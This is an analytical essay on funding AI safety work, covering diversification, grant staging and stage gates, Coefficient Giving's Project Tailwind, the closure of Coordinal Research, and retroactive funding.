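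Diminishing returns are a better reason than risk aversion to spread money across views of AI. Investors diversify because a large loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps, but for a funder who counts microdooms, averting 20 is twice as good as averting 10. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is very hard, in which case only theory helps, and a 40% chance that it is ordinary engineering, in which case only defences against misuse help. In whichever field turns out to matter, the first $50m averts 100 microdooms and the next $50m averts 50. Putting $100m into theory averts 90 on average (0.6 × 150), while splitting it averts 100 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100). If the second $50m did as much as the first, putting it all into theory would avert 120 on average, and splitting it would still avert 100.

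Total spending in a field is what matters here, so a small funder can reasonably back one view. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* does this, favouring technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. The same policy would be much riskier for Coefficient, which supplies most of the field's money.

A funder can run out of staff time before it runs out of money. Suppose a $500,000 research project would avert 8 microdooms per million dollars, against 3.4 for the incident body. The project does better per dollar, but it averts only 4 microdooms in total, while the body averts 34. If the project takes 60 hours to vet and the body takes 100, the body averts about five times as many microdooms per hour of vetting. A funder with more money than its staff have time to grant should therefore favour larger grants or investigate each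 one less. Coefficient Giving is doing both. It made most of its grants above $20m against global catastrophic risks in 2026, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

### Hits-based giving

Hits-based funders back many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. *Our grantmaking process*, one fund's account of its criteria, gives the example of a niche policy proposal that might be completely ignored or might influence national governments. It compares the approach to venture capital, where a firm invests in many startups and profits from a few.

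The comparison is imperfect because a failed AI safety project can leave the world more dangerous, whereas a venture capitalist can lose only the money invested. Venture capitalists also find out fairly reliably which companies succeeded. A funder who believes that each grant has a 10% chance of a hit should expect ten failures in a row 35% of the time. If the true chance is only 2%, ten failures in a row happen 82% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence of bad judgement. After thirty failures the figures are 4% and 55%, which is much more informative, but few funders will make thirty comparable grants before AI has changed drastically. They have to learn from intermediate steps instead, and stop paying for projects that fail early steps.

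### Spending now or later

Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It also expects other donors to bring far more money, so its own later grants would add less. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, also uses this second reason to explain why Coefficient is accelerating its giving to global health.

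A donor can compare a dollar saved with a dollar given today by multiplying three guesses:

*value of waiting = growth of the money × chance that it is still useful × good done by a later dollar relative to one today*

Suppose a donor's shares would grow by 50% in two years, there is a 70% chance that the money could still make a difference by then, and each dollar would do half as much because so many others would be giving. The expected impact of waiting is then about 0.53 times that of giving now (1.5 × 0.7 × 0.5), so the donor should give now.

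The last guess could be far too low. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses saving money to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve extremely fast. If a dollar then bought three times as much useful work as it does today, the product would be 3.15 and the donor should wait. That depends on people being able to direct and check the work in time. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* expects attention to be scarcer than money, especially for important projects that are hard to reason about, and points out that the time left to start new projects is shrinking.

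It is therefore a bad idea to delay funding new organisations. A donor can buy computing power at short notice in 2028, but not a team that has worked together since 2026. Leicht expects that newly rich donors in American AI politics will have to either give the few existing groups more money than those groups can use well, or wait. 80,000 Hours warns that the shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money by years, even when donors want to give now.

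### If AI share prices fall

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote a list of questions, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026 and published it the next month with comments from about five people. His first question is how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

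Chen then asks how much of the field's funding would be lost with it. The OpenAI Foundation and AI company employees are obviously exposed, and he suspects Tallinn and Moskovitz are too. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic was expected to be worth billions. Companies also give directly, but as Stan notes, founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few firms.

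An organisation that expected $5m a year from a donor's AI shares might suddenly get $1m if the shares fell 80%, and would have to dismiss most of its staff. A 10% chance of that fall is an average loss of only 8%, so the average understates the risk to the organisation.

One commenter suggested that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less in such a world. That is plausible if prices fell because the technology had stalled, but much less so if models kept improving and prices fell for another reason, such as cheap competition or higher interest rates. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot.

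Donors have some reason to hold AI shares, because they would be richest in the futures where AI advances fastest and safety work may be most urgent. But this gives them little reason to hold only one company's shares. *Most donors get risk wrong* observes that many people with AI equity keep their wealth in a single stock while giving only to very large charities backed by randomised trials. Holding a single stock exposes them to a large risk that does nothing for their giving. In July alone, chip and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1tn in value. Yet these donors avoid the risk of funding new organisations, which need someone to take it.

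Founders can protect themselves by getting the second year's money in cash at the start, and they should be able to keep it. Some grantees of FTX's Future Fund had to return money after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the view that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares wouldn't be clawed back, even if the whole industry collapsed.

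Rising share prices could also make safety groups depend more on money from Anthropic's shareholders. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that safety groups avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing future funding or jobs. It exaggerates in calling Anthropic's leaders roughly the field's sole funder, since most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. But the claim could become much closer to the truth once Anthropic's founders start giving. The incident body might have to publish findings that hurt the company's share price, so it should limit how much money it accepts from Anthropic's shareholders.

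### Project Tailwind

A funder that pays in stages can act quickly without committing the full amount on a first impression. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, is the largest attempt to do this for new AI safety organisations. The table lists its stages, as described in the funder's answers to founders' questions.

| Stage | Amount | Length | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
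| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2m | 9–18 months | Developing an idea, building a team and testing the approach |
| Seed | $2m–$20m | 18–36 months | Launching an organisation and expanding it |
| Scale | $20m–$200m or more | Not specified | A new organisation with world-class founders, or a proven one that wants to grow |

The incident body's $10m request is a seed grant, and a trial investigation would fit the pre-seed stage. A team can skip stages. Resolution's $160m shows how much Coefficient will give at the start when it trusts the founders. Other organisations get large grants after years of work. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, for example, received $68m over three years, more than twice what Coefficient had given it in the previous four years.

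In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving asks for "philanthropic founders", people driven to build something from nothing who care more about solving big problems than making big profits. But it wants their budgets to include competitive salaries. Promising candidates submit a proposal with their track record, relevant abilities and plans, and then pitch to the team in a short meeting. The strongest may go straight to the meeting. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that don't bear directly on catastrophic AI risk or that its systems flag as AI-generated, and it doesn't promise everyone a reply.

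Founders can bring their own idea or take one from a list. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas and says that each has the backing of a grantmaker who has studied the problem and would like to pay someone to solve it. Somebody may already be working on a listed idea, and existing teams can apply. An idea apparently needs the support of only one grantmaker, which lets unusual projects through but also gives that grantmaker a stake in them. A grantmaker who proposed an idea, recruited a founder for it and recommended the grant will find it hard to recommend closing the project.

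Coefficient is also using talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days and workshops run with other organisations. A bounty widens the search beyond the people grantmakers already know, but it could also reward scouts for finding founders who pitch well, whether or not they can build anything. Paying half the bounty only when the founder passes a first test of the plan would reduce that problem.

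Results will take time, since even a nine-month grant made on the day of the launch would run until June 2027. By then Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) will have to decide which projects deserve more money. In its guidance to founders, it doesn't specify what would count as an idea going badly. It is more specific in global health, where it is offering staged grants to new or growing funds and will weigh whether each could attract at least $100m from other donors and spend it cost-effectively. AI safety has no equally obvious measure of success, so each organisation needs its own.

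### Setting a stage gate

A stage gate is a test that an organisation must pass before it gets more money. The incident body's founders have already written down a date and a sign of failure for each step of their chain, and a funder can turn these into gates.

Among the steps that can be tested, it is usually best to start with the one whose test has the lowest cost divided by its chance of ending the project. Some steps can't be tested in time. No two-year project, for example, could check the guess that a successful remedy lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Even among testable steps, the best one to test first may not be the least certain. Suppose a test of access costs $1m and has a 50% chance of ending the project, while a test of adoption, using a remedy that another group has published, costs $2m and has a 70% chance of ending it. Testing access first costs $2m on average (1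 + 0.5 × 2), and testing adoption first costs $2.3m (2 + 0.3 × 1), even though adoption is the step more likely to fail.

The pilot should be a real investigation of one incident, running from January to June 2027. Asking developers for their terms isn't enough, because access can amount to a few days in the company's offices, as it did for METR and Redwood at OpenAI.

Before the pilot starts, the funder and founders should agree in writing on what would end the funding. "Good progress on access" is too vague a test, because everyone will have a reason to see progress. A usable test would be that funding ends unless, by 30 June 2027, a developer has let the investigators read the complete logs of a serious incident, run the model, and publish without the developer's approval. The funder should approve the choice of incident, because otherwise the founders could pass the test by investigating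 something trivial for the friendliest company.

A strict deadline will also stop some good projects. If a body that would eventually get access has an 80% chance of getting it by June, the deadline will wrongly close one in five such bodies. The agreement could allow a single three-month extension if a developer has signed but not yet delivered the logs. Looser terms would encourage the founders to ask for another extension in September.

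### What a $1m pilot is worth

Information is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose the incident body's pilot costs $1m on top of the $10m grant and shows for certain whether developers will give access. The funder could instead spend the money on work that just meets Linch Zhang's bar of 1 microdoom per million dollars.

If developers give access, the body's gross effect is 180 microdooms, twice the original 90. The 40% chance that others would have done the work reduces this to 108. Displaced work subtracts another 10. The risk of false reassurance arises only if there is an investigation, so the average loss of 10 becomes 20 in the half of cases with access. That leaves 78. If developers refuse, the body achieves nothing and still displaces other work, for a net effect of −10. The average of the two outcomes is 34, the same as the earlier estimate.

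| Microdooms | Access (50%) | No access (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect of the $10m grant | 78 | −10 | 34 |
| Gain over spending the $10m at the bar | 68 | −20 | 24 |
| Gain if the pilot comes first and the grant follows only if there is access | 67 | −1 | 33 |

The pilot adds 9 microdooms on average, as much as another $9m would at the bar, because in half of cases it keeps the funder from spending $10m on a body that couldn't investigate anything.

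Real pilots give less certain results. A developer might cooperate over one embarrassing but harmless incident and refuse after a serious one. If the pilot's result is right 90% of the time, the pilot adds only 4.6 microdooms, and below about 80% the funder would do better to skip the pilot and make the full grant. A pilot also delays the main work. If starting six months later destroyed more than a sixth of the main work's benefit, because the remedy missed the next training run, the pilot wouldn't be worth the delay.

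Some tests aren't worth doing because no likely result would change the funder's decision. Suppose the founders assume that investigators would find a hidden cause 60% of the time, and a study could establish whether the true rate is 50% or 70%. The body's net effect would be 25 microdooms at 50% and 43 at 70%. Both are well above the 10 that the money could achieve elsewhere, so the funder would make the grant either way.

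Staging is risky when the money comes from AI shares, because the grant could lose most of its value before the body reaches its gate in June 2027. The funder can avoid this by setting aside the full $10m in cash when the pilot begins and releasing it only if the body passes.

### How Coordinal ended

Ronak Mehta's unusually frank account of closing Coordinal Research shows how a project can run for a long time without reaching a decisive test. Coordinal had told donors on Manifund that AI agents were already accelerating AI development while safety researchers lagged behind in using them. It planned to build tools for those researchers and systems that would do alignment research themselves. The plan assumed that automated research was coming regardless, that the world would be safer if safety research got it sooner, and that a tiny team could build something the large developers wouldn't.

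Mehta had left a job in machine learning. He and Jacques Thibodeau spent much of the first half of 2025 applying to four funders for grants, without success. Then an investor who had turned them down came back, and with some smaller backers they raised $125,000. After computing and contractors, that would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for about six months at most. They spent cautiously because they didn't know what they would need for the next round of fundraising. They ran workshops at MATS, joined a startup programme, tried a second product and parted in October. Mehta found another co-founder in November and parted from him in late January 2026.

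He then tried two last things. The first was to improve his system's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. In about a month, with $30,000 of computing, its average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, and it significantly outperformed the reference solution on three of the seven tasks. The second was to build an app that would let any researcher paste in a project and set the system to work. In February he showed it to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta was burned out and decided to stop unless someone funded him. Coefficient considered a budget of $1m for a year and declined in April, citing a lack of research experience.

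The $125,000 was the smallest part of the cost. Mehta also spent about $5,000 a month of his savings for long periods, and he estimates that the several jobs he did, often alone and unpaid, would have cost close to $1m a year at industry rates. He ended up with working software and considerable technical skill, though newer AI models soon matched or beat his benchmark results.

He blames himself for trying to do too much, showing his work to hardly anyone and being slow to act on doubts about his co-founders. He had also refused to estimate how much Coordinal would reduce existential risk, because he thought such numbers meant little and expected smart funders to see the argument without them. He now thinks he probably should have made an estimate. Given what Coefficient said when it declined, an estimate alone might not have been enough.

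More generally, he complains that grants too small for the work may do harm, because they keep founders going without letting them finish anything. He thinks founders need 6 to 12 months without raising money, which is a good argument against splitting a grant into tiny stages. Tailwind's pre-seed grants partly meet that need, since they start at $200,000 and last at least nine months, but two engineers with large computing bills would need far more than $200,000.

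A gate could have saved Mehta most of a year. He thinks he should have run the benchmark 6 to 10 months earlier, and it used less than a quarter of the money he had raised. A friend could have tried a rough version of the app in summer 2025. Good results would still have left the biggest doubt, whether Anthropic or someone else would build the same thing anyway. To test that, the founders could have agreed to stop or change direction if a general coding tool matched their system on a fixed set of safety tasks by a certain date. Such a test is much easier to design now that we know how good Claude Code became.

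### Why organisations with money rarely close

Coordinal, Arkose and the Center for AI Policy all closed after funders declined to fund them further. It is much rarer for an organisation that still has funding to decide that its plan isn't working.

Running out of money is a poor substitute for deciding when to stop. Arkose held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals and reported that 78% said the first call sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of participants gave feedback straight after the call, so if the 78% refers to them, the confirmed share of all participants is about 41%, which could still be a good result. Arkose applied to every major funder of such work over a year, received little or no feedback, and closed without learning whether the funders doubted its evidence or just preferred other projects.

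Founders and staff have reasons to carry on, because they like their colleagues, need their salaries and have told everyone that the work is vital. They can also put off stopping by changing the goal. If no developer opens its files, the incident body could become a training course for investigators, then a publisher of reports about incident policy. Each change might be sensible, but after two or three it would be unclear what counted as failure. Changing the activity is easier to defend if the founders still want to influence the same decision and write a new gate for the new plan.

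Funders also have reasons to keep grants going. Ending one means disappointing people they know and admitting to a mistake, while a small renewal postpones both. Suppose a funder starts 20 organisations and expects four to achieve their main goal, but only two have closed after three years. About 14 of the remaining 18 will probably miss their goal. If each spends $2m a year, together they spend $28m a year that could have paid for two or three new incident bodies. The funder won't know exactly which 14 they are, but it should have identified some of them at the gates.

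It helps if someone who didn't recommend the original grant decides whether to renew it. A funder can also promise three to six months of salaries to any team that closes at a gate. This costs far less than funding another year and lets staff look for better jobs before their savings run out.

Founders sometimes close an organisation because they have found a better use of their time. The founder of QURI, which builds software for making estimates, took a safety job at Google DeepMind without waiting for QURI's money to run out, believing the job had a higher expected value. Users lose little because, according to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, three of QURI's tools will stay online with basic upkeep, and the two that will formally end hadn't functioned for some time.

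An organisation can also stop one activity and carry on with others. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, prints the annual letter of Balsa Research, a group he founded that campaigns against an American shipping law. Balsa had given about $60,000 to two teams of academics, and neither had yet produced meaningful results. Balsa admits in the letter that it overvalued peer-reviewed publications and underestimated how hard it would be to find suitable scholars. It now does more of the research itself.

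### Reviewing old grants and paying for results

Balsa's admission covers a small sum, but few larger funders publish similar admissions. Hazell writes that AI safety grantmakers such as Coefficient have a strong record of starting valuable organisations and careers that wouldn't otherwise have existed. He worked at Coefficient, and a list of successes isn't enough to judge that record without the failures and the cost of both.

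Because a lot of new money is coming, some people want a proper review of how the last large influx was spent. Before FTX collapsed, its Future Fund gave many individuals budgets to distribute as grants, a practice called regranting. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worries that the field may be returning to that freewheeling style, and asks which grants did the most harm. He also reminds people that their answers will be public. A public thread won't get complete answers, partly because people who know about a bad grant may have learned of it in confidence or may want money from the same funder.

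A review would be more reliable if someone with no stake in the old grants examined a random sample of them. The reviewer would check the founders' predictions and also look at some rejected applicants, since a funder that never backs a failure may be turning down too many risky but promising projects. Reviewing 20 grants at 30 hours each would take one person about 15 weeks, so the reviewer should ideally be someone who wouldn't otherwise be making grants. Lightcone Commons takes a less laborious approach and lets donors see records of its evaluators' recommendations, so that they can decide whom to trust. Those records will become more useful once it is clear how the grants turned out.

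Retroactive funding pays for a project after it has succeeded. A funder announces that it will reward, say, the discovery of an unknown cause of a serious AI incident. Investors pay for the work in advance and collect the reward if it succeeds. The funder doesn't have to predict who will do well, and investors have a reason to look for good teams and drop bad ones. Optimism, a blockchain project, has rewarded software developers in this way since 2021. Nobody can count averted catastrophes the way Optimism can count a program's users, so a funder of AI safety would have to reward intermediate results.

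The reward has to be large. If a $1m investigation has a 50% chance of success, investors need a reward of at least $2m to break even, and more if they doubt that the funder will still have the money. A funder whose wealth is in AI shares would have trouble making a convincing promise to pay.

Retroactive funding can also reward reckless projects. Suppose a project has an even chance of averting 100 microdooms or adding 150. On average it adds 25 microdooms of risk, but its investors collect a reward if it succeeds and pay nothing for the damage if it fails. The funder could prevent this by paying only for projects that, counting possible harm, could be expected to reduce risk when they began. It would then have to judge what people could reasonably have expected at the time, which is nearly as hard as deciding whether to make the grant upfront.
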